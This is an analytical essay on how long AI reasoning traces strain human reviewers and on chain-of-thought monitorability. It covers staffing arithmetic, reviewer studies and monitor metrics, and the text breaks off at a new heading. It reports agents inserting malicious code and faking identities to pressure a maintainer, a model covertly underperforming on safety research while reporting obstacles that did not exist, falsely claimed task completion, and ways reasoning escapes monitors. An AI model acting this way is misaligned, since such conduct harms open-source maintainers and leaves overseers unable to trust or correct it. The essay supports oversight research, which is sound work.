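| Tokens | Words | Time at 238 words a minute | Time at 100 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 3 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 27,000 | 20,250 | 85 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| 78,000 | 58,500 | 4.1 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 | 52.5 hours | 125 hours |

The record of a long agent run, including the files and web pages the agent read, could be a million tokens long. Someone reading six hours a day would need almost nine working days to read it at the faster speed and 21 at the slower one.

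Many traces are much shorter. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the quality of a model's reasoning, includes an experiment in which the average trace length ranged from 503 tokens for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to 2,773 for DeepSeek-R1. At 238 words a minute, a person would need less than two minutes to read a trace of 503 tokens and about nine minutes to read one of 2,773. Reading one such trace is easy, but reading many of them is difficult.

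### How many readers a company would need

Suppose a company wants people to read 10,000 traces a day, and each reader reads for six hours, or 360 minutes. The number of readers it needs is 10,000 times the minutes per trace, divided by 360. For traces of 27,000 tokens, that is about 2,360 readers at 238 words a minute and 5,630 at 100. For traces of 78,000 tokens, it is about 6,830 and 16,250. If traces also arrive at weekends and each reader works five days a week, the company has to employ 40% more people, or about 9,560 for the longer traces even at the faster speed. A large company could employ enough people to read short traces, since 10,000 traces of 1,000 tokens need only 88 readers at the faster speed.

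The number of readers the company needs grows in proportion to trace length. If traces grow from 27,000 tokens to 54,000, it needs about 4,730 people instead of 2,360, and after two more doublings it needs 18,900. A team that stays at 2,360 would read half of the traces after the first doubling and an eighth after the third. If the company's models also handle twice as many tasks each time trace length doubles, it needs four times as many readers each time.

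The workload can almost double without any change in the model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines the time per task as output tokens divided by output speed. It currently lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort at 19.2 minutes per task and 45 tokens per second, which implies about 52,000 output tokens per task, compared with the September average of 27,000 from an earlier set of tests. By the same calculation, 10,000 outputs a day would now need about 4,540 readers. At the lowest effort setting, the same model writes about 9,100 tokens per task, which would need about 800 readers. A company's choice of tasks and settings can therefore change the number of readers it needs more than any improvement in the readers could.

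### Writing speed against reading speed

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. That is about 19 times as fast as an average person reads, and 45 times as fast as someone reading carefully at 100 words a minute.

Measured speeds vary around this figure. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) vs. Grok 4.5 (High)* lists 102 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Grok 4.5, about 19 and 11 times the speed of a person reading 238 words a minute. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 62, or 12 times reading speed, and Astra's 45 is more than eight times reading speed. Special hardware can widen the gap. According to Digital Today, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 reached 981 tokens per second, or about 44,000 words a minute, on chips from the company Cerebras. The same reader would need about three hours to read one minute of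 that output.

These speeds aren't strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis now divides a model's output by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token, but Sol's figure of 102 tokens per second seems to count only the time after text starts to arrive. Sol's first token took about 92 seconds to arrive. If Sol was writing hidden reasoning at the same speed during that wait, it produced about 9,300 tokens before the customer saw anything, and reading them would take half an hour.

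The difference in speed matters most when a person is supposed to stop a harmful action before it happens. An agent writing 100 tokens a second produces 6,000 tokens in a minute, which take a person 19 minutes to read. Unless the agent pauses until the person has finished reading, the person may learn of the action only after it has happened. Keeping up with one model that writes at this speed around the clock would take 76 people, each reading six hours a day.

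### What skipping and skimming would save

Few people would read every word of a 78,000-token trace. They can skip repeated text, skim, or search, and a reviewer may need only one passage. The table shows each of these shortcuts applied to traces of that length.

| How the person reads | Time per trace | Readers for 10,000 traces a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every word, at 238 words a minute | 4.1 hours | 6,830 |
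| The first three quarters, at 238 | 3.1 hours | 5,120 |
| The whole trace, skimming at 450 | 2.2 hours | 3,610 |
| The whole trace, scanning at 650 | 1.5 hours | 2,500 |
| The first three quarters, scanning at 650 | 68 minutes | 1,880 |
| One passage of 500 tokens, already located | 1.6 minutes | 44 |

Traces contain text that the model could have done without. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) cut traces short and told the model to answer from what remained. Keeping only the first three quarters barely reduced accuracy, and with only the first quarter, nearly half of the originally correct solutions stayed correct. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that models use 5 to 20 times more computing than they need on simple tasks, mainly because they check too much and explore too many alternatives. If a 78,000-token trace were padded to the same degree and a reader could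 skip all the padding, reading it would take 12 to 49 minutes instead of 4.1 hours. But the traces in the cutting experiment averaged only about 2,400 tokens, and the 5-to-20-fold figure comes from simple tasks, so neither result shows that most of a very long trace on a hard problem is padding.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that traces continue well after the model first reaches the correct answer, but a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell where that point is. The model may also move away from a correct answer later. Text that adds nothing to the answer can still matter for oversight. In the invented trace about the average of an empty list, the decision to make the test pass without telling the user comes near the end, so a reader who stopped after three quarters could miss it.

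Skimming saves more time than cutting the last quarter. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated speeds of 450 words a minute for picking up the main ideas and 650 for finding particular words. These values are rough, because Brysbaert found little support for Carver's theory that readers have five separate speeds, apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Even at 650 words a minute, the company needs 2,500 people, and they wouldn't all look at the same things. Some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* went first to the model's plan, others went to key assumptions and results, and others looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty.

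A computer search takes almost no time, but the reader has to know what to search for. A search for "sabotage" would miss the sentence "I will just return 7 for an empty list and move on."

Reading only one passage saves by far the most time. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) gives an example where the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning for a correct 12-line program. The whole trace would take 23 minutes to read at 238 words a minute. The model used 1,496 tokens to choose a method, which would take under five minutes to read, and 211 to check the solution, which would take 40 seconds. A reader who only wants to know whether the model checked its work can therefore cut reading time by a factor of 35.

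Reading only a 500-token passage of a 78,000-token trace cuts the reading time by a factor of 156, which reduces the staff needed from thousands to 44. But this estimate leaves out the time needed to find the passage. If a person has to scan the whole trace to find it, the scan alone takes an hour and a half, and the staff needed rises to about 2,500. Nearly all of the saving depends on software that can find the right passage.

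## What people understand and catch when they read long traces

People miss many errors even in very short traces. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers one trace to check. The traces explained a model's verdict on whether the conduct in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers made faulty versions of sound traces by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

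| Fault in the trace | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

In the terms used for monitors, these readers had recall of 39% to 69% and a false positive rate of 15.5%. They did worst on missing steps, which were also the most common fault the researchers found in ordinary traces from six models. A missing step leaves no wrong sentence to notice, so the reader has to work out what should have been there.

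These rates would be a serious problem for a company that checks 10,000 traces a day. If ten of them were missing an important step, readers this accurate would flag about four of the ten, along with roughly 1,550 harmless traces. Trained reviewers might do much better than online workers, though. The researchers also chose moral questions as a hard case, because they often have no agreed answer to check the reasoning against.

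Workers who agreed with the verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error. Agreeing may have made them less likely to report errors, or spotting an error may have led them to disagree. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned it at random. Compared with neutral wording, confident words such as "definitely" cut the odds that a worker reported an error by about 39%, but barely changed how much workers trusted the model.

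In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates each check ten solutions to grade-school arithmetic word problems, which have answers that readers can check. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained an error. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, found the faulty step 66.1% of the time and took 65 seconds per solution. A student who marked every solution as incorrect would have judged 90% correctly. On average, these plain-text readers must have accepted at least 1.6 of the nine faulty solutions.

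Other students saw the same reasoning as a diagram with linked boxes. They judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly and found the faulty step 85.2% of the time. They were slightly faster, though that difference could be due to chance. A better layout can therefore help, but readers then rely on software again, because a language model produced the diagrams. The researchers left out longer problems to avoid overburdening the students.

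### Following how a trace fits together

A reader may catch a wrong sum and still misunderstand how the model got from one step to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace influenced a later one. They used 30 traces of grade-school mathematics problems by two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. To find the real influences, they deleted one sentence before a target sentence and had the model generate the target again from the remaining text before it, with no randomness. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the target.

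For each question, participants had to choose which of four marked sentences would change a later target sentence if it were removed. They were also shown how the changed sentence would begin. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than 48%. Neither spending longer on a question nor having a technical background made a difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%), so the difficulty depends partly on the model.

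One question shows what the test measures. The problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is which sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though a reader might expect it to be the sentence that restates the problem. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". It would presumably still have used the 60 metres a little later.

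The test therefore partly measures whether people can predict the order in which a model writes things down. A person could fail it and still notice a wrong calculation or a plan to cheat. But the test does give readers a reason not to skip sentences to save time, because a sentence that looks like filler may have changed what the model wrote next.

In longer traces, readers also have to keep the whole argument in mind. In *When the Chain Breaks*, nine experienced users of reasoning models reviewed a trace that contained errors. Several complained that such traces were too long and had no summary, and one said the model usually forgets the method it used earlier. Some checked claims in a browser or against their own knowledge, which takes time that estimates based on reading speed leave out.

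The researchers built a tool that uses web searches to check a trace's factual claims and a logic program to check whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It draws the steps as a diagram and marks suspected errors in red. Sixteen people tried it in 50-minute sessions on two traces, one of them 97 steps long. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but no comparison group read plain text, so the ratings don't show that the tool made anyone more accurate. One participant said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". In a separate test on 13 traces, about 31% of the sentences the tool flagged were real errors, so readers would have to rule out the rest.

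Raw traces can be tiring even when they are short. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, showed 100 people five questions about overlapping jobs and positions, each with a model's answer and some reasoning. One group of 25 read raw R1 traces. The other groups read summaries of those traces, explanations a model wrote afterwards, or brief traces in a fixed format. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

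| Rating | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Fixed-format traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw traces printed in the paper are a few hundred words long and take a minute or two to read, yet participants rated the mental demand of reading them near the top of the scale. These ratings measure how the text felt to read, and the study didn't test whether people noticed errors. A summary can also feel clearer because it omits something. In one example, the raw trace includes a remark that records listing a French politician as an Anglican bishop look like data errors, and the summary leaves this out.

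### How many hours expert checking takes

Some research projects pay specialists to label every step of a model's reasoning as right or wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 hours of work on 200 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. Each solution got a first check and three rounds of review, which took perhaps 40 minutes each if all four were equally long. Most of the annotators had advanced degrees, and they could consult the official solutions. One of the models took up to 15 minutes to write a solution.

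The annotators read finished proofs, which the models had set out in about nine clear steps each. The researchers had removed solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps. A raw trace for the same problem would also contain the false starts, so checking it to the same standard would probably take more than 2.5 hours.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a dataset of 1,236 raw traces averaging 4,418 tokens. Labelling every step would have been too laborious, so GPT-4 first grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, and wrote a short summary of each. Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, helped to reach the answer, contained an error or reflected on earlier work, making about 64 judgements per trace.

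The whole dataset has about 5.5 million tokens, which Claude Fable 5.1 would produce in only 70 tasks at its September average. Reading it once would take about 290 hours at 238 words a minute, or 680 hours at 100. The annotators judged 27% of the reasoning redundant, so skipping it would save about a quarter of the time.

Labelling by section saves effort but loses detail. For *When the Chain Breaks*, ten annotators relabelled 13 of the DeltaBench traces sentence by sentence, covering 2,030 sentences in total. They flagged errors that the original labels had omitted, including some that the model had later corrected.

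### Legibility as a separate cost

A short trace can still be slow to read if the wording is hard to follow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the written reasoning of today's models as "usually, but not always, human-legible". AISI also evaluated GPT-6 Astra and found that it writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but contained more phrases with unclear meaning.

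AISI expected that readers with the right context, such as knowledge of OpenAI's cybersecurity classification levels, would understand some of these phrases but not others. An outside evaluator may therefore need more time than an OpenAI employee to read the same trace. AISI tested single exchanges, but it had preliminary evidence that the wording becomes less clear in later turns of a multi-step task. If so, agent trajectories, which are the longest texts, would also be the hardest to follow.

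Uncompressed wording can also mislead readers. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code modularization (splitting code into separate parts). GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described the workaround as bypassing the rule. OpenAI called Astra's wording more ambiguous but didn't conclude that Astra was hiding anything on purpose. A person could read Astra's version at full speed and miss the cheating unless they kept the task's rules in mind.

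Another example from the system card shows how compression slows a reader down. The problem concerns particles that decay as they fly towards a detector wall. At a Lorentz factor of 20, a measure of how close they are to the speed of light, one third of them reach the wall. What factor would let two thirds reach it? Sol's trace ended with this line:

`20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)`

OpenAI had told the model to alternate upper- and lower-case letters, which may have pushed it towards symbols, so this is not a typical trace. Here is one way to spell out the same reasoning:

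> Particles decay at random, and faster ones travel farther before they do. The share that reaches a wall at distance d, in suitable units, is e^(−d/γ), where γ is the Lorentz factor. At γ = 20 the share is one third, so d = 20 × ln 3. For two thirds to arrive, d must equal γ × ln(3/2). Setting the two expressions for d equal gives γ ≈ 54.2, so the answer is A.

The long version has about 80 words, or perhaps 120 tokens, and the short one has about 20 tokens. Suppose a physicist checks the long version in 45 seconds but needs a minute for the short one, because they have to work out where the two logarithms come from. The short version then takes eight times as long per token. Someone who doesn't know the physics could look up the assumptions in the long version, but the short one doesn't state them.

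The same effect could cancel out much of the time shorter traces save. Astra's average output in September was about a third as long as Fable 5.1's. If a person reads Fable's text at 238 words a minute, they have to read Astra's at more than 82 words a minute to finish sooner. Some measured speeds for studying ordinary text are below that. AISI's published results don't include reading times, so it is unclear how much Astra's style slows people down.

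### What people find when they read without a checklist

Automated monitors and text searches usually work from a description of what to look for. A person reading the raw text can notice behaviour that nobody thought to describe, which is a good reason to have people read at least some of it.

In the summer of 2026, AISI ran routine tests of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, with internet access and with the filters against misuse turned off. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. AISI called the behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive". *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models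 and found 19 actions outside the scope of the tasks. Reviews like this can combine human reading with software, so people may have read far fewer than 122 runs in full. The actions were also suspicious in themselves, so this case supports reading whole trajectories more than it supports reading the reasoning in particular.

Manual reading has also exposed faults in tests. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra checks whether a monitor can tell that the model acted without the user's confirmation. When OpenAI staff read the cases that the monitor seemed to have missed, they found that most didn't involve hidden reasoning. In some, the model had said it would provide code but not run it. In others, the user had given approval in a later message that the monitor couldn't see. Astra had scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test among longer traces of similar length, which would have suggested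 that its traces were easier to monitor. After the review, OpenAI concluded that the difference wasn't meaningful. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases its staff read.

Two users of the tool from *When the Chain Breaks* each found an unexpected pattern in a single trace. In a trace about a baseball record, a doctoral student noticed that the model first wrote that it was unsure of a statistic and later treated the same number as a fact, without new evidence. A mathematics student noticed that a subtraction mistake kept producing impossible digits and that the model kept returning to adjust earlier digits. The tool had marked errors in both traces, but the students identified the patterns themselves by going back to the model's text.

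DeltaBench drew on far more reading, all 1,236 traces. The researchers used the annotators' labels to derive a list of 23 specific types of error. They also found that about 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work did not help it reach the right answer, so a reader who sees "wait" in a trace shouldn't assume that the model is about to fix something.

It is hard to estimate from these cases how productive manual reading is, because people publish what they find and rarely report the hours they spent on traces that contained nothing unusual.

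### How detection might change with length

None of these experiments measured how the share of errors people catch changes as traces get longer. Zhou and colleagues used only solutions of four to seven steps, and the raw traces in the rating study were a few hundred words long. One of the two traces in the tool study had 97 steps, but the researchers collected ratings and comments in that study instead of detection rates. All of these are far shorter than outputs of 27,000 or 78,000 tokens.

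Readers could get worse at detecting problems as traces get longer, because attention fades and a conclusion may be many pages from its premise. They could also get better if a longer trace gives several clues to the same problem. False alarms will probably become more common. A reader who wrongly flags 1% of sentences, independently of one another, will flag about 10% of clean traces with ten sentences and 78% of those with 150. The 13 traces that the ten annotators relabelled averaged roughly 150 sentences.

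The experiments differ from oversight in other ways. Some participants had the task of finding errors, and most of the traces they saw contained one. A reviewer at an AI company might read hundreds of harmless traces before a bad one. The planted faults were mistakes in facts or logic, so the results don't show how often people would notice a model planning to deceive its user.

Researchers could measure the effect of length directly by putting the same passage, such as the decision to return 7 for an empty list, into traces of 1,000, 10,000 and 78,000 tokens. They could then record how often readers notice it, how often they flag clean traces and how long they take. The time required may be one reason to avoid such an experiment. At 100 words a minute, one reading of the longest trace takes almost ten hours, so 100 readings would take nearly 1,000 hours, about twice the work reported for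 all of Hard2Verify.

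## Whether longer traces give a monitor more evidence

The experiments with human readers don't show whether people catch more or less as traces get longer. OpenAI has measured how trace length affects AI monitors, and in most of its tests they did better with longer traces. Guan, Wang and colleagues report the main results in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 announcement.

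### How OpenAI scores monitorability

The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the monitor's recall, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Flagging everything scores 0 despite perfect recall, and flagging nothing also scores 0, so a monitor can only score well by distinguishing bad cases from harmless ones.

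For comparison, the online workers who checked short moral explanations in *Critical or Compliant?* would score about 0.33 on missing steps and 0.58 on contradictions.

Guan and colleagues chose g-mean² because it doesn't depend on how common bad cases are, so they can compare models that misbehave at different rates. The more familiar F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, does depend on it. If a monitor flags 99% of bad cases and passes 99% of good ones, its F1 is 0.99 when half of the cases are bad but only 0.66 when 1% are, while its g-mean² is 0.98 in both situations.

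But g-mean² doesn't show how much work false alarms cause. If 10 traces out of 10,000 are bad, a monitor with the rates in the first example catches nine of them and flags 1,998 harmless ones.

### Three kinds of test

In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the addition influenced the model's answer. They might add to a four-option question that a Stanford professor favours D. In more realistic versions, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, or tell the model that the user wrote the anecdote it has to judge.

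However, the model might have chosen D without the note. In the paper's example, a model without the note guesses at random and picks D 25% of the time. With the note, it follows the professor 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. The note raised the share by 60 percentage points, so at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 71%, of the D answers must be due to it. A monitor gets full credit for recall if it flags at least that share. This is lenient, because the note caused 94% of the D answers in the example, and a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get full credit.

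Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. One problem gives the distance a muon, a short-lived particle, travels before it decays, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three methods for solving it, all using special relativity. When a model gets the answer right, the monitor has to find one of the listed methods in the trace. The monitor is scored only on recall because wrong answers aren't clear negative cases. The model may have used the right method and made an arithmetic mistake.

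Outcome-property tests concern behaviour that researchers can confirm without the trace. For example, researchers ask a model for code that meets an impossible requirement. If the code passes its tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of cheating.

### What more text adds

Guan and colleagues ran several OpenAI models at different effort settings and used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. Traces got longer as effort rose, and the monitor's score (g-mean²) tended to rise with trace length. The monitor generally did best when it had the actions and final answers as well as the trace. Scores were generally quite low when traces were very short or the monitor had only the actions.

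Shortening a trace can remove evidence that a monitor could use. A shorter version of the invented trace about the average of an empty list might read, "Empty list divides by zero. Return 7." A monitor could still notice the odd value, but it couldn't tell that the model thought the 7 was a typo, considered telling the user, and didn't.

Monitorability also largely followed the number of reasoning tokens during the reinforcement learning runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run.

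A longer trace doesn't always give a monitor more evidence, though. As a check on their tests, Guan and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its traces became much shorter and its score on the tests dropped. The length then levelled off, but the score kept falling as some traces came to consist of filler words such as "Weasel".

Early in that run, the score per token rose because the traces shrank faster than the score fell. A person who has to read every word might get more evidence per minute from a shorter trace, but less evidence overall.

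Some misbehaviour leaves little evidence in a trace, however long the trace is. In one set of tests, tools failed or essential information was missing, but some models still claimed to have finished the task. These tests produced the clearest cases in which the monitor had no evidence to use. Such a lie takes almost no planning, so a model doesn't need to write about it first.

The link between length and monitorability may also be weaker for models from other developers. Guan and colleagues tested three such models but used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may be better at reading OpenAI's traces. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the tests and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other researchers can now run those tests.

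*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the tests to compare Google's open-weight model Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a version that refines many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces in every test but was about as easy to monitor. The researchers still suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways a reader can't see. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved in the only available outcome-property test, so the comparison leaves out the cases that matter most for catching misconduct.

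### The cost of keeping reasoning long

A small model that reasons at length can often answer as well as a larger one that reasons briefly. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation overall. They call this extra computation, along with a possible small loss of ability, a "monitorability tax". In the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Monitoring Monitorability*, they claim only that using the smaller model *can* make monitoring easier.

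The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2,000 tokens for a task, and one with 25 billion needs 12,000. The smaller model would use about 1.5 times as much computation, and a person reading everything it produced would have six times as many tokens to read.

| | Large model, low effort | Small model, high effort |
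|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| Tokens written | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Relative computation | 200 | 300 |
| Reading time at 238 words a minute | 6 minutes | 38 minutes |

The company pays for 50% more computation, but a person needs six times as long to read the whole trace. Paying for the extra computation makes much more sense if software reads the trace.

Guan and colleagues also tried asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in reply. This improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests, though they call the finding preliminary. A company could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases, instead of having the model generate long reasoning in every case. But the model writes the extra reasoning after it has acted, so a warning may come too late.

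### Shorter and empty traces in GPT-6 Astra

Developers have mostly had commercial reasons to shorten traces instead. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, one of the models with shorter traces, reports that monitors shown only the trace did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. This was in ordinary tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything.

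OpenAI attributed most of the overall gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. OpenAI compared traces of similar length from the two models to separate the effects of length and wording.

| Test setting | What the monitor looks for | Gap between the models at longer matched lengths |
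|---|---|---|
| ShadeArena | A malicious side task carried out during ordinary work | Largely closed |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | Cheating to pass tests that can't be passed honestly | Largely closed |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | Influence of a section of the medical case that researchers removed and put back | Largely closed |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | Influence of the patient's own diagnosis | Persisted |
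| Destructive Actions | Destructive actions by the model | Persisted |

A difference in trace length alone can lead a monitor to catch more of one model's bad cases than another's. As a simplified example, suppose a monitor catches 30% of bad cases from short traces and 80% from long ones, whichever model wrote them. It would then catch 70% of the bad cases from a model that writes long traces 80% of the time, but 50% from a model that writes them 40% of the time.

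Matching by length therefore tests whether Astra's text is less informative than Sol's. It doesn't make Astra easier to monitor, because users get the traces Astra actually writes. At medium effort, these traces were substantially shorter than Sol's, and Astra scored lower in almost every test setting.

In the two settings where the gap persisted, it did so because of what the traces contained. The information that researchers added changed how often Astra gave a particular answer, but the traces supported that answer with what looked like independent grounds. For example, if a patient writes, "I think I have Lyme disease," the model might give that diagnosis more often, while each trace cites only the rash and the joint pain. That reasoning may be medically sound, and even a careful reader of a single trace can't tell that the patient's opinion influenced the diagnosis. Researchers can detect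 the influence only by comparing many answers with and without the opinion.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. In the patient-opinion test, for example, Astra's answers more often acknowledged using the patient's view. But not all of the gain came from openness. In one ShadeArena task, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra.

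### Reasoning that is never written down

An empty trace doesn't necessarily mean that the model did no reasoning. AISI estimated the difficulty of the competition math problems that a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long humans need to work on problems that the model gets right half the time. OpenAI reports that the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

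A problem that takes a person ten minutes is therefore well beyond what Sol can usually solve silently but well within Astra's range. AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate, since a model could recall answers to problems it saw in training instead of working them out. AISI also had limited testing time and drew no conclusion about Astra's overall monitorability. The result concerns mathematics, and a model planning fraud or sabotage may rely on silent reasoning to a different degree.

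In their November 2026 study, Pachocki and colleagues looked for the causes of silent reasoning across the stages of building a model. They found that it improves with some changes to a model's architecture and as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity here measures how well a model predicts text before any reasoning training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace.

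If better prediction brings more silent reasoning, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because better prediction is the central aim of the first stage of training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong author draganover collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading developers to publish their models' perplexity and silent reasoning ability. The evidence is a correlation between the two, and a developer could still train a model to write down reasoning it could do silently.

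The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring traces works best against harms that require complex reasoning. Silent reasoning therefore matters most for harms that need little thought. OpenAI's newer models have generally been better at deliberately evading monitors that read only the trace, although Inc. Russia reports that in some tests models with more control over their traces were no more successful.

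A trace can also leave out decisions that nobody asked the model to hide. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on AI safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety version and about 16% on the capability version, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

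In most of the sessions where the researchers first noticed the problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Some traces expressed a brief ethical doubt, and a person who read one from start to finish might have found nothing more. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model finds such tasks questionable but doesn't want to refuse them openly.

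### Why misleading traces can be longer

An Anthropic study seems to contradict the finding that longer traces are easier to monitor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. They called a trace faithful if it mentioned using the hint. Unfaithful traces were longer on average.

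Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Guan and colleagues mainly compared the same models at different effort settings. Chen and colleagues compared traces that mentioned the hint with traces that didn't, across questions of varying difficulty. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. Models also write more on harder tasks, so hard questions can produce traces that are both long and unfaithful, even if more effort on the same question makes a trace more revealing.

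In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions at each effort setting and always uses the hint.

| Questions | Effort | Tokens per trace | Traces that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 500 | 60 of 100 |
| Easy | High | 1,500 | 80 of 100 |
| Hard | Low | 2,000 | 20 of 100 |
| Hard | High | 6,000 | 40 of 100 |

Raising the effort from low to high increases the number of faithful traces from 80 to 120 out of 200. Within each setting, however, faithful traces are shorter on average than unfaithful ones. They average 875 tokens versus 1,500 at low effort, and 3,000 versus 4,875 at high effort. A researcher would therefore conclude that longer traces are better evidence when comparing effort settings, but worse evidence when comparing traces within a setting.

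Difficulty may not fully explain why some traces are longer. "The professor says D, so I'll pick D" is eight words long, while an argument for D that appears independent may take hundreds. In that case, the extra length comes from justifying an answer rather than finding it, much as in Astra's traces about the patient's opinion.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers often made models easier to monitor. But letting the models write longer responses during training could reduce this benefit, even when it improved their performance.

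*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes what a trace contains more precisely by using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks. Before reading the trace, a monitor has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model cheated on a given task, the same as for a coin toss. If an ideal reader of the trace could always put the chance of cheating at either 90% or 10%, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the trace would carry about 0.53 bits of information.

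Monitoring can work only if the trace carries some information about the output, but Anwar and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because the monitor also has to extract that information. They call one source of failure the information gap. Adding 10,000 tokens to a trace may add information, repeat what is already there, or make the relevant information easier for a weak monitor or a tired person to miss.

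### Training models to write informative traces

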